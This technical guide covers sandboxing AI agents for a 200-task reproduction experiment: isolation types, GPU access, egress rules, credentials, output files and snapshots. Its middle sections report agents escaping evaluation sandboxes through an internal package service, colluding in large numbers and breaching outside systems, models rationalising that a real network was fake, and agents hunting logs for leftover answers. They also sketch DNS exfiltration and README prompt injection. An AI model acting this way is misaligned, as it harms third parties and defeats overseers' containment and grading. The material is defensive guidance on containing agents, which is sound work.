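CubeSandbox did less well under load. When the testers requested 10,000 sandboxes at once, 7,740 worked, or 8,860 if they retried the first command. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have set up CubeSandbox in the best way. For the reproduction team, a failed sandbox would matter far more than a two-second delay.

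Containers need the least memory because they share a kernel and can share cached files. If twenty containers from one image read the same 1 GB reference file, the host can keep one copy in memory for all of them. Twenty microVMs each run their own kernel and normally keep their own copy of the file. gVisor doesn't need a full guest kernel, but every sandbox runs its own copy of gVisor alongside the agent's processes. The overhead depends heavily on the workload, so a team short of memory should measure it with one of its own tasks.

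Compatibility is mostly a problem for gVisor, because its developers have to reproduce Linux's behaviour call by call. In Perot and Chen's demonstration, gVisor runs Chrome, Docker and three agents. However, Docker Compose, which starts several connected containers together, sets up name lookup in a way that doesn't work with gVisor's networking, so Perot and Chen had to replace the containers' names with fixed addresses.

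A microVM runs a real Linux kernel, so most software behaves as it would on a physical machine. A container also uses a real kernel, but it is the host's, and the image digest doesn't cover it. If prompt A's runs land on updated machines and prompt B's on older ones, the runs use the same image but different kernels. The difference will rarely affect a statistical analysis, but it can affect code that depends on newer kernel features. With microVMs, the team can choose the guest kernel and record its version with the image digest.

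Containers run on almost any Linux machine. gVisor has nearly as few requirements. Perot and Chen use it on an ordinary virtual machine from Google's cloud and report that one of their agents also runs in gVisor on a Raspberry Pi. MicroVMs need access to the processor's virtualization feature. Many cloud servers are themselves virtual machines, so a team has to rent a whole physical server or use nested virtualization, which lets one virtual machine run others inside it.

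### Why operators chose differently

Sandman runs its sandboxes as containers on a shared kernel, with few of the available restrictions. The agent's code runs as root, with no system-call filter, no user namespace and a writable file system. The containers aren't privileged, so they don't get root's full powers over the host, and they hold no credentials for the cluster's management service. Yan and colleagues explicitly do not claim protection against hostile code in another container on the same machine.

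Yan and colleagues say they didn't choose stronger isolation because microVMs would have needed physical servers or nested virtualization, and gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that Sandman uses to block outgoing traffic. They haven't measured how much gVisor would reduce performance. The hardware argument against microVMs isn't conclusive, since they ran CubeSandbox with nested virtualization on the same type of cloud server that they used to test the container systems.

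The choice is easier to defend if the main danger is error. Sandman runs code that Amazon's own models write for programming tasks, and ordinary mistakes in such code seldom get past the kernel. But an agent could install a package containing code designed to escape. The machines also run containers from other jobs, so an escape would harm their owners too.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training the company's first open-weight model with disposable sandboxes spread over more than 20 clusters. At first the company used only gVisor, a stronger form of isolation, but it later needed a second kind. As it added more complicated tasks, including some that used Docker Compose, a growing number of them ran into missing Linux features and subtle differences in behaviour. Some of these tasks belonged to outside benchmarks that the company considered a high priority.

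Reflection AI switched those tasks to Kata Containers, which runs each sandbox in a virtual machine while cluster tools continue to treat it as a container, and kept gVisor for the rest. The company uses Cloud Hypervisor as the virtual machine monitor and describes the change as nearly a drop-in replacement. Its account shows that incompatibility was a real problem, but not how large, because it didn't publish the number of affected tasks or any difference in scores.

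The switch was probably easier because Reflection AI enforces its network rules in a component separate from the isolation software. Sandman applies its rules inside the sandbox and depends on the host kernel's packet filter, which is partly why it is tied to plain containers.

Subtle differences are more worrying than immediate crashes for anyone comparing variants, because they are harder to notice. If a library behaves slightly differently in the sandbox, the agent may spend several turns on a problem that exists only there. The reproduction team can mix gVisor and microVMs across its 200 tasks, provided that both prompts attempt each task under the same kind of isolation.

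In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) train programming agents without containers, partly because container images take up so much disk space and partly because many researchers lack permission to manage containers on the machines they use. Each task gets a private directory and a mount namespace. The Linux command chroot then makes that directory the root of the file system for the task's processes.

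Each task has a compressed copy of its project and a Python environment of about 100 MB, in place of an image. This reduced storage from 605 GB to 89 GB for SWE-bench Verified, the 500 programming problems that Amazon also used, and from 295 GB to 13.5 GB for SWE-smith, a larger set. The SWE-smith reduction may be overstated, because the researchers seem to have kept only the tasks that worked with the default installation commands, roughly 20,000 out of 50,000.

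In one training run, preparing an environment took about 24 seconds on average without containers and 89 seconds with them. The advantage depended on how busy the disk was. With 256 environments on one machine, preparation took 116 seconds without containers and 124 with them, and whole attempts took longer without containers (551 seconds versus 431). Splitting the same load between two machines cut preparation without containers to 21 seconds.

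Yuan and colleagues state that their isolation is lighter than a container's and less suitable for untrusted or potentially malicious code. Every sandbox uses the same Python installation and can access some of the host's system directories. If those directories are writable, one agent can change the software that the next agent uses. The reproduction team's code is untrusted by definition, so the saving doesn't justify using this method.

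The change also affected scores. Yuan and colleagues graded the same set of patches from one model in both systems, and the success rate was 13.4% in the standard containers and 14.8% in their own system. The results differed on seven tasks, all of which passed only in their system. A larger model's patches produced eleven disagreements, all in the same direction. The researchers trace the disagreements to known limitations of their environment. They had removed some tests that couldn't run and ignored the failures on nine tasks that they couldn't repair. The gap between the two systems is as large as the difference many prompt comparisons try to detect, so a team shouldn't compare a new score with an old one from a different kind of sandbox.

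Outside these projects, separate kernels are common. In Prasakis's table of 22 sandboxes for agents, which includes his own, twelve give the agent a separate kernel and seven share the host's kernel by default. The remaining three offer both or rely on a language runtime, which limits code to what the software running its programming language allows. He selected the products for a study of microVMs on Macs, so the table isn't a fair sample of the market. It omits the sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's coding tool, which he groups with products that don't provide a separate kernel.

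### GPUs

Sandman's sandboxes run on machines without GPUs, and Reflection AI keeps its sandbox fleet apart from the GPUs that train and run its models. These setups therefore offer only limited help for research agents that need a GPU. If 30 of the 200 published results involve training a neural network, an agent can't reproduce those 30 in a reasonable time on CPUs alone.

A program uses an NVIDIA GPU by opening a device file and sending commands to NVIDIA's driver, which runs in the kernel. A container shares the host's kernel, so giving it GPU access means trusting a large additional body of code that runs with full kernel privileges on the host. A system-call filter helps little, because most commands use the same general-purpose system call and the filter can't read the data that the call points to.

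The driver also weakens the guarantee that an image digest provides. Some NVIDIA libraries must match the driver version, so container tools usually supply them from the host when the container starts. If somebody updates the driver between prompt A's runs and prompt B's, part of the software changes even though the digest stays the same, so the team should record the driver version for every run.

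In gVisor, a component called nvproxy passes GPU commands to the host's driver. Perot and Chen install NVIDIA's driver on the host, turn on nvproxy and let the sandbox use all of the driver's functions. gVisor still protects the rest of the host's kernel, but a bug in the driver could expose the host. A team can reduce this risk somewhat by allowing only the functions its tasks need.

With a virtual machine, the host can assign the whole GPU to one sandbox. The guest kernel then runs its own copy of the driver, and a hardware unit in the host limits the GPU to that sandbox's memory. A bug in the driver would give the agent's code control of the guest kernel, which the team didn't have to trust. This is the strongest separation of the three, though not every microVM monitor supports it. The host also has to reset the GPU after each run to clear its memory. A snapshot of the virtual machine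 generally doesn't include the GPU's state, so the sandbox can't start as quickly as CubeSandbox's did.

Assigning a whole GPU to each run also limits how many runs can happen at once. Running each of the 30 tasks once with each of the two prompts requires 60 runs. At two hours per run, these take 30 hours on four GPUs.

Sharing GPUs could shorten this. The simplest way is to let several containers use one GPU in turn. The driver keeps their data separate, but by default it doesn't stop one container from filling most of the GPU's memory, which can make another fail even if its agent did nothing wrong. The speed of each run also depends on what the other containers are doing, which matters when there is a time limit. Some data-centre GPUs can instead be divided into partitions, each with its own memory and processing units. This prevents most interference, but a model that needs the GPU's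 full memory won't fit in a partition.

When a task needs a GPU only to query an existing model, the team can keep the GPU out of the agent's sandbox. Perot and Chen give all eight of their GPUs to a single container that runs the models, and three agents in separate sandboxes send it requests over the network, so the agents' code never touches the GPU driver. This doesn't work for the 30 training tasks, where the agent's code has to run on the GPU. For those, the team would do best to assign a whole GPU to each run, use machines that hold nothing else of value, and run both prompts on the same model of GPU.

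## What the code can reach over the network, and what leaves the sandbox

A separate kernel doesn't restrict code that uses the network normally. If the agent follows instructions in task 17's README to upload the configuration folder, the upload works as well from a microVM as from a container. The team also needs rules for outbound traffic (egress), inbound connections, and the files it copies out at the end.

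### Four egress policies

| Policy | Installing software | Fetching data | Reading papers | Where code can send data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No egress | Only what the image contains | Only files the team copied in | Only papers the team copied in | Nowhere directly |
| Local package mirror | Any package the mirror supplies | Only files the team copied in | Only papers the team copied in | To the mirror, and to whatever the mirror can reach |
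| Approved list | From approved package sites | From approved archives | From approved sites | To approved services, and perhaps through them to others |
| Open access | From anywhere | From anywhere public | From anywhere public | Anywhere |

With no egress, the team has to predict what each task needs. This is mostly easy for a reproduction task, since the team already has the data and the method description, but software is harder to predict. If the image lacks a statistics package the agent needs, the agent has to implement the method itself or give up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes no egress the default for cybersecurity evaluations, except for the connection to the model. The reproduction team doesn't need that exception, because its agent loop runs outside the sandbox.

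Sandman's outbound rules block everything except traffic within the sandbox and replies to connections from outside. The replies have to get through because the training program sends its commands over the network and waits for the results.

A package mirror is a server on the team's own network that supplies copies of public packages. The team can fill it once and then disconnect it from the internet. Every run then gets the same versions, and a malicious release like the LiteLLM ones can't arrive afterward. Many mirrors instead fetch a package from the public registry the first time it's requested. This lets the agent install almost anything, but the mirror needs its own internet connection and will pass on malicious releases too.

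A proxy usually enforces the approved list. The sandbox can connect only to the proxy, which forwards requests to destinations on the list and refuses all others. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists egress control as mandatory, because without it an attacker who has misled the agent can take data out, or take remote control of the machine, with no further exploit. The guidance is for developers working alongside the agent, so it suggests asking the user about any destination that isn't on the list. In 400 unattended runs, nobody is there to answer, so the proxy should refuse such requests and log them. After a few trial runs, the log will show which sites the tasks need.

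The network rule has to work below the level of the agent's tools. NVIDIA points out that software checking tool calls can't monitor what happens once a command has started another program. For example, a filter that rejects any command containing "curl", a common download tool, won't block a Python script that opens the same connection itself.

Name lookups also need a rule. Before connecting to a site, a program sends a DNS server a query for the site's numeric address, and that query can be forwarded to a server run by the owner of the name. Code can therefore send out a short message by putting it in the name it looks up, even if every later connection fails. NVIDIA recommends allowing only designated, trusted DNS servers. A trusted server may still forward the query, so it is safer for the proxy to do all lookups, and only for names on the list.

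Open network access suits an agent that has to search the web for literature, but it also lets the agent read pages written to mislead it and send any data anywhere. In the reproduction tasks, the agent could look up the published number. Anthropic refers to a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online. The model was running without its usual cyber safeguards, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. When an evaluation of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic now wants to establish first whether the evaluators can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

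For the 200 reproduction tasks, a disconnected mirror is probably the best choice because the agent can install most of what it needs and the data is already in the sandbox. Both prompts should run under the same network policy, since network access can change scores.

### Approved services are part of the boundary

If the team approves a code-hosting site so that agents can download a paper's software, an agent can also upload the team's files to a stranger's project, since anyone can open an account there. Allowing only download requests reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because a request can carry data in the web address. Approving a site that fetches other web pages for its users, as some translation and archiving sites do, gives agents access to much of the rest of the internet.

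A service inside the organisation can have the same effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets.

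The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach a package service inside the company that had internet access to download packages. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the package service had undiscovered flaws. Isolation therefore depended on software designed to distribute packages rather than to contain untrusted code.

The package service also connected the agents with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. All of them used the same copy of the package service, which, as METR understands it, its makers hadn't designed to hide one user's activity from another. Each sandbox could be perfectly separate from its neighbours on the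 host and still share this service with them. (Runs that exchange messages are no longer independent, which also matters for the statistics.)

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also didn't check OpenAI's report, which came out on the same day. The counts are therefore approximate, but the finding that a shared service connected the agents appears in both accounts.

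The reproduction team could avoid the problem by not having a package server. Python's standard installer can install packages from a folder, so the team can download the packages once and attach the folder to every sandbox as read-only. A read-only folder has no internet connection, and one run can't leave anything in it for another. If the team needs a server, it should prevent sandboxes from writing to the server, hide each run's requests from the others, and block the server's own access to the internet.

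OpenAI has since changed its design so that breaking into one sandbox or one supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It is also isolating software that processes model outputs and could be compromised through them. Ziv Karliner, who runs Pillar Security, argues more broadly in an SC Media commentary that the boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on the agent's output. His security company has an interest in this view, but the incident supports it. For the reproduction team, this means listing the mirror, the proxy, the DNS server, the log collector and the results store, and checking what each can reach, whether a sandbox can write to it, and whether another sandbox can read what was written.

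Monitoring might have limited the damage. OpenAI already had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but wasn't using it on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, though this estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. People also saw warning signs but didn't act on them. In late May, one internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know what the messages meant.

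The tasks also contributed to the incident. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every challenge has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to succeed. The reproduction team can't guarantee this, since some published results are wrong, but it can accept "I could not reproduce this" as a valid answer so that an agent has an acceptable way to stop.

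### Keeping credentials outside

Some of the 200 datasets might be in an archive that requires a login key. Putting the key in the sandbox as an environment variable is easy, but every program the agent starts can then read it, including any malicious package the agent has installed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues for keeping credentials out of the sandbox, because those that never enter it can't leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model.

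The agent's script asks the proxy for a file without sending a key. The proxy identifies the sandbox that sent the request and checks that it may download from this archive. It then adds the key, forwards the request over an encrypted connection and returns the file. NVIDIA recommends this general approach, which it calls secret injection.

A proxy that only forwards an encrypted connection can't read the request or add a key to it. The sandbox therefore has to send its request in a form the proxy can read, and the proxy has to open its own encrypted connection to the archive. The proxy should add the key only for that exact site, and leave it out if the archive redirects the request to another site.

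This hides the key from the agent but doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. If the key permits deleting files, the agent can delete files through the proxy. The team should request a key that can only read the datasets the experiment needs and that expires when the experiment ends. For model providers, a spending limit serves the same purpose. AISI routes its researchers' calls to model providers through an intermediate layer, which lets it record the calls and control costs.

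A cloud machine can also usually get temporary credentials for other cloud services from a metadata service at an internal address. A container on that machine may be able to get them too. A rule that blocks the internet but allows internal addresses will leave the metadata service reachable.

On Amazon's cluster, sandboxes without the outbound rules could obtain tokens from this service because a setting let its replies travel two network steps, which is enough to reach a container. Yan and colleagues found this exposure in two of the four groups of training runs they studied, but deliberately didn't test whether the tokens led to usable credentials. Sandman's outbound rules now block the service, but the setting is unchanged, so other workloads on the cluster without these rules are still exposed.

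### Connections into the sandbox

Blocking outgoing traffic doesn't stop another machine from connecting to the sandbox, and a sandbox that takes commands over the network has to accept some connections. Earlier versions of the program that runs commands inside Sandman's sandboxes didn't check who sent the commands. In a live test, Yan and colleagues used an unrelated container on the same cluster to run commands in sandboxes with the outbound rules in place.

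This fault could have corrupted results as well as weakened security. Anyone who could reach a grading sandbox could change its files and therefore the score. If the reproduction team made the same mistake, an agent working on task 18 could alter the data for task 17. Yan and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had exploited the fault, but they hadn't audited for it. The program kept no log of requests, so there is probably no way to find out now.

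Each sandbox now has its own secret token, which the caller must include with every request except a health check. Network rules also allow only the machine that hosts the sandbox and the training program's own containers to connect to the program's port. The agent runs as root in the same container as the program and might find the token there. Because each sandbox has a different token, the agent could use it to control only the sandbox it already controls.

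Adding both the inbound and the outbound rules raised the median time to create a single sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds, a small delay in a run of many minutes. It is harder to make sure that every way of getting a new sandbox applies the protection. In one of Amazon's training experiments, tokens protected the grading sandboxes that came from a shared pool. But when the pool returned certain errors, the software created a sandbox directly, without a token. This happened in 2,361 gradings, or 4.3% of the total.

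### A declared rule and an enforced one

Sandman can label a sandbox "egress denied". In another live check, all six sandboxes with that label reached the internet. The label was only text attached to the sandbox. A modified version of the managing software installed the rules that blocked traffic, but the version that created these six did not.

The damage was small, since the six were test sandboxes and Yan and colleagues found the rules on all 2,540 labeled sandboxes already on the cluster. Sandman now applies the label only if it also installs the rules, and in follow-up tests, connections and name lookups were blocked. The original mistake is easy to repeat on other systems. Kubernetes, for example, accepts a network policy even if the cluster has no software to enforce it, so the policy has no effect.

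Reading the configuration would not have revealed either of Sandman's faults, but trying the forbidden connections did. The reproduction team can do the same with a short script. From inside a sandbox, it should try to reach:

- a test server that the team runs on the internet, once by name and once by numeric address
- the cloud's metadata service
- the cluster's management service
- another sandbox

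The script should also try to send the sandbox a harmless command from an unrelated container, without the token. Every attempt should fail. The same attempts to reach the test server should succeed from an unrestricted machine; otherwise, a failure might only mean that the server is down. The outbound attempts would have caught the six mislabelled sandboxes, and the inbound one the missing authentication.

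The script should run in sandboxes that the software creates exactly as it creates the real ones. Checking one sandbox by hand wouldn't have revealed the 4.3% that came by a different route, so it is best to test every sandbox before the agent starts. Sandman now does something similar for grading, with a probe inside the sandbox that checks outbound access, processor and memory limits, the user account and several other settings against the declared configuration. It can't verify a setting that nobody declared. When the researchers deliberately declared the wrong time limit and the wrong seed for Python's hashing, the probe rejected all 240 sandboxes. It also found an unplanned error in 85 sandboxes, where the memory limit was 16 GB in one place and 8 GB in the other.

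A statement about network access in a prompt, like a label, does not restrict what the code can reach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models reached the internet during evaluations in an outside partner's environment and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organisations.

Anthropic's prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and neither Anthropic nor its partner knew. Anthropic found the incidents, which involved six runs, only when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI's disclosure. It concludes that it should have checked every access path before starting and monitored the logs in real time. It now asks for a configuration check before every evaluation.

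It also recommends writing the boundary as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a fact about the environment. A model wrongly told that it is offline may take a real website for part of the exercise. An instruction remains correct even if the network turns out to be open. The reproduction team should put the same sentence in both prompts.

A simple connection test would have revealed Anthropic's open path. It probably wouldn't have revealed OpenAI's, because the direct route was closed and the weakness was in a permitted service. To look for weaknesses of that kind, Anthropic asks its partners to have the model try to escape before the evaluation, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is a lot of work for a small team. Offering the sandbox fewer services takes less work, because the team doesn't have to test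 the ones it removes.

How far these incidents apply to ordinary research is debatable. The models had reduced safeguards and were asked to break into things. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, running a model with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A reproduction agent is therefore much less likely to attack anything. But misconfiguring a network is just as easy in ordinary research, and a malicious package or README can exploit the mistake regardless of the model's own tendencies.

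The team should not count the model's good behaviour as a barrier either. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. In August, it added two problems with the models themselves: reasoning that explained away evidence that the network was real, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

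### Handling what comes out

Data leaves even a sandbox with no network, because the team copies out the agent's results. Those files warrant as much suspicion as the code that wrote them, because the machine where someone opens them probably has a network connection, credentials and other people's work on it.

The team should decide in advance which files it will accept. For task 17, these could be the reported number, the script, the list of installed packages and one results table. Copying out the whole working directory is riskier because it may include files that other software runs automatically. NVIDIA warns in particular about configuration files for coding assistants, which can define hooks (commands that run at certain moments, often outside any sandbox). A researcher who opens the agent's folder in such an assistant could run the agent's code on their own laptop.

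**Patches.** Applying a patch doesn't normally run any code. The danger comes later, when somebody runs the tests or a tool loads a changed file. The team should reject patches that touch files outside the project or that change hooks, test settings or automated build instructions, and apply the rest in a grading sandbox without network access. A person should read the patch before it goes into a shared project, where a build system may run it with real credentials.

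The grader in Amazon's main training runs didn't yet exclude test-settings files such as conftest.py, but there is little sign that agents exploited this. Yan and colleagues later searched 72,496 distinct patches from only some of those runs. Ten answers that had counted as correct in training included such a file, and on inspection none of the files had changed the verdict.

**Data files.** A data file is riskier if its format can contain instructions as well as values. Python's pickle format can, so loading an untrusted pickle file can run any code its author chose. NumPy's array files can contain pickled objects, although current versions of NumPy don't load them by default. Plain formats such as CSV and JSON contain only values, so the task should require one of them. But a spreadsheet program may treat a CSV cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, so it is better to read the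 file with a script.

Programs that read complicated formats also have bugs, and a maliciously crafted file can exploit them. It is safest to read the file first in a grading sandbox, which checks its size, column names and the type of each value, then writes a new file containing only what passed. If the result is an archive, the script that unpacks it should reject entries that would be written outside the target folder and stop at a fixed total size, because a small archive can expand to fill a disk.

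If a language model grades a written report, the report can contain instructions aimed at that model, just as a README can contain instructions aimed at the agent. The grading model should therefore have no tools or credentials, so that a successful injection can spoil only one score.

**Model checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of a neural network's weights, the numbers it has learned. Each of the 30 tasks that train a network will produce at least one. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training networks, traditionally saves checkpoints with pickle, so loading one can run code. Recent versions load only weights and a short list of harmless types by default. Some older versions had a flaw that let code run even with this restriction on, so the setting isn't a substitute for a sandbox.

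The safetensors format avoids the problem because its files contain only arrays of numbers and their names and shapes. The team should require it for those 30 tasks and rebuild each model from code that somebody has read, since some model-loading tools can run code that comes with the weights. If an agent still produces an old-style checkpoint, the team can convert it in the grading sandbox, with no network access, and copy out only the converted file. Any tests of the model can run in the same sandbox, so the original checkpoint never reaches a researcher's machine.

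## Saving and restoring a sandbox's state

Deleting a sandbox also deletes work that the team may want again. Suppose an agent has spent 40 minutes on task 17 installing a statistics package, cleaning the data and loading it into a running Python session. If the machine then fails, or the team wants to try a different prompt from that point, the agent has to redo that work unless the team saved a snapshot of the sandbox.

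### Disk snapshots and memory snapshots

A disk snapshot holds the sandbox's files, including the installed package and the cleaned data. A new sandbox started from it has those files but none of the running programs, so the agent has to open Python and load the data again. The snapshot includes file changes nobody anticipated, whereas checked reuse restores only what its developers thought to record.

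A full memory snapshot also holds the memory of every running process and the state of the processor and virtual devices, so the restored sandbox continues from the next instruction with its data still loaded. According to Firecracker's *snapshot support* documentation, the memory, the device state and the disks are separate files. Whoever restores the snapshot therefore has to supply the disks as they were when the memory was saved.

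A mismatch between the files and the running process causes confusing errors. According to *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), if only the files go back to an earlier state, the process still holds contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. If only the process goes back, it works on files that have changed since. In task 17, the Python session might hold 10,000 rows while the file on disk has 9,400, and the agent would have no way to tell why.

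### How copy-on-write makes copies cheap

Copying all of a sandbox's memory and files for every snapshot would be slow. With copy-on-write, the original and the copy share everything at first, and the system duplicates only the parts that one of them later changes.

For files, the system stacks read-only layers under one writable layer. When a program changes a file from a lower layer, the system first copies that file into the writable layer. To take a snapshot, the system freezes the writable layer and puts an empty one on top. Some file systems copy only the 4 KB blocks that changed, which helps with large files. Memory works in a similar way. A copied process gets its own table of memory pages, but the table points to the same pages as the original's until one process writes to them.

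This saves a lot because each of an agent's actions changes little. When Dong and colleagues recorded an agent searching for fixes to SWE-bench Verified problems, each step changed an average of 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files.

Their sandbox, DeltaBox, takes advantage of this. After an action, the agent's process makes a frozen copy of itself, and the file system gets a new writable layer. To roll back, DeltaBox ends the current process, switches to the earlier layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy. Saving a checkpoint took 10.83 milliseconds on average, all of it while the agent was waiting for the model. Rolling back took 1.86 milliseconds, or 9.29 if DeltaBox had already discarded the frozen process and had to rebuild it from a saved file.

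On the same workload, CubeSandbox took 840 milliseconds to save a state and 644 to restore one. E2B, another microVM system, took 1,072 and 425. These delays matter for an agent that tries many fixes and keeps returning to earlier states. In the recorded searches, which averaged about 26 saves and 28 restores each, saving and restoring took 46% of the running time with CubeSandbox, 42% with E2B and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

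Some of DeltaBox's speed comes from weaker separation. The other two systems copy a whole virtual machine, whereas DeltaBox keeps all the branches of a task inside one. The branches share a kernel, a network proxy and any files outside the task's project folder, and DeltaBox doesn't restore any of these. If an agent installed a package outside that folder, the package would survive a rollback and be visible to the other branches. The reproduction team would save state perhaps once per run, so taking an extra second to copy the whole virtual machine would barely slow its work.

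### What a restored sandbox is missing

A snapshot saves only the sandbox's end of a network connection, so the server at the other end may have closed the connection by the time the sandbox resumes. If two copies resume, both may try to use the same connection. Firecracker doesn't guarantee that connections survive, and AWS's guide to its microVM service, *Working with snapshots*, tells developers to check them and reconnect where necessary.

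Restoring a sandbox also can't undo changes the agent made outside it. Downloading a package a second time is harmless, but if the agent added a row to a shared database, the row remains after a rollback, and the resumed agent may add it again. Dong and colleagues point out that undoing such changes needs help from the remote service, such as a transaction the service can cancel.

The scaffold usually stores the agent's conversation with the model, so that is outside the sandbox too. If the team restores the files from minute 40 but keeps the conversation from minute 55, the model will refer to scripts that don't exist. The scaffold should therefore save the conversation, the number of turns used and the remaining budget with each snapshot. Some model providers also store conversations on their own servers, so the scaffold has to return to the right point there as well. Even then, the model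 may reply differently to the same request, because the snapshot doesn't control the provider's random sampling.

Snapshots usually omit GPU memory too, so a program training a neural network has to write its weights to a file before the snapshot.

### Environments that agents build for other agents

Thousands of later runs can start from one disk snapshot. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and evaluates its agents. One unit of about 160 machines serves around 3 million sandboxes a day. In one week, the platform used more than 150,000 workspaces, each with the code and dependencies for a particular task.

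People can't prepare that many environments by hand, so DeepSeek has agents do it. An agent works in an ordinary sandbox, installing software and testing it. At any point it can call the function pack_diff, which takes an incremental disk snapshot containing only the changes since the starting image. Other sandboxes can then start from this snapshot. An internal platform checks the quality of these environments before they are used for training or evaluation.

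DSec keeps the operating system, the task's workspace and the agent's tools in separate read-only layers and combines them when a sandbox starts. A team can then upgrade a tool by replacing one layer instead of rebuilding every image that contains it. But the team has to record the version of every layer, because the digest of the operating-system image alone doesn't identify which workspace and tools the agent had.

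The agent that builds an environment may need the correct answer to check that the task works. If the builder leaves the answer behind, the agent being tested can find it. DeepSeek's agents have searched logs and other platform files for leftover answers. DeepSeek gives builders and tested agents separate accounts and removes leftover build data from the writable layer before packing the snapshot. Huang and colleagues evaluated the platform's performance but not these precautions, so it is unclear how often tested agents can still find an answer.

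If the builder saves a snapshot with the answer in it and then deletes the file, the new layer only hides the file, and the answer remains in the frozen layer below. An agent with root access inside a microVM might be able to read that layer directly. A memory snapshot is harder to clean, since the answer could be in the memory of any program that read it. For the 200 reproduction tasks, the team should never put the published number in the building sandbox. The builder can check that the data loads and the packages work without the number.

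### Long experiments in short-lived sandboxes

In a sample from early 2026, half of DeepSeek's container sandboxes lasted longer than 17.4 minutes, and about 1% lasted longer than three hours. Long runs are more likely to be interrupted, and DeepSeek routinely interrupts training jobs itself to make better use of its GPUs. When a job is interrupted, DSec pauses its sandboxes. It freezes a container's processes and moves much of their memory to disk. For a microVM, it saves a memory snapshot and shuts down the virtual machine. In both cases, the next request resumes the sandbox.

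The agent loop also has to survive interruptions. DeepSeek's loop used to run inside the GPU job, so an interruption destroyed the loop but not the sandbox. To recover, the software went through a log of past commands and reused their recorded results instead of running them again. Starting with DeepSeek-V4.1, the loop runs on DSec, outside the GPU job, and the restarted job reconnects.

Pausing preserves everything in a sandbox, including anything that has gone wrong. An alternative is to run each stage of the experiment in a fresh sandbox. For one of the 30 tasks that train a neural network, the first sandbox could prepare the data, the second could train the network, and the third could evaluate it.

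Each sandbox mounts its inputs read-only, so a faulty script can't damage them. For their tests, Dong and colleagues put the project's source code and Python environment on a read-only disk. The training sandbox writes a checkpoint to external storage every ten minutes. If the machine fails after 110 minutes, a new sandbox loads the latest checkpoint and repeats at most ten minutes of work.

For training to resume properly, the checkpoint should include the network's weights, the optimizer's internal values, the step number, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators. The program should write each checkpoint under a temporary name and rename it when it is finished, so that a crash can't leave a partial file that looks complete. The storage should let a run add checkpoints but not change old ones or touch those of another run. The next stage should load each checkpoint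 as carefully as any other file from an untrusted sandbox.

The team passes only the files it has specified from one stage to the next, just as Yan and colleagues move only a patch into the grading sandbox. Each stage takes somewhat longer to start, but the final result depends only on things the team can list.

### Branching from a shared state

Snapshots also let a team run the first part of an experiment once and reuse it for several variants. The team runs one variant to step *t*, saves the sandbox and the conversation, and then continues from a separate copy with each prompt or model.

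Suppose the shared part takes 40 minutes, the remainder takes 20, and the team has four variants. Four complete runs take 4 × (40 + 20) = 240 minutes of sandbox time. With branching, the total is 40 + (4 × 20) = 120 minutes. If the team can run four sandboxes at once, either method takes an hour, so branching doesn't produce results any sooner. It does save machine time and the cost of repeating the model calls in the shared part.

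However, branching measures a variant's effect only from step *t* onward, given the history that another variant produced, whereas complete runs measure its effect from the start. Suppose an agent works on task 17 for 40 minutes under prompt A, and the team then switches one copy to prompt B, which tells the agent that it must rerun everything. An agent given prompt B from the start might have written a single script to do this. The agent in the branch inherits whatever prompt A led to, perhaps a dozen commands typed by hand.

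A little notation makes the difference exact. Let *S*(A, B) be the success rate when A produces the history and B continues from it. Then:

- Complete runs measure *S*(B, B) − *S*(A, A).
- Branching from A's history measures *S*(A, B) − *S*(A, A).
- The difference between these two results is *S*(B, B) − *S*(A, B), the benefit of having B produce the history.

For example, suppose prompt A succeeds on 60% of complete runs and prompt B on 70%, but B succeeds on only 62% when it takes over from A. Branching would show a gain of 2 points instead of the 10 shown by complete runs. Branching can also overstate the gain, if B is good at finishing work but bad at starting it. When the variants are different models, the second model also has to continue a conversation it didn't write, which may put it at a disadvantage.

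Branching also leaves out any run that fails before step *t*. If prompt B's main benefit is preventing early failures, the branches can't show it.

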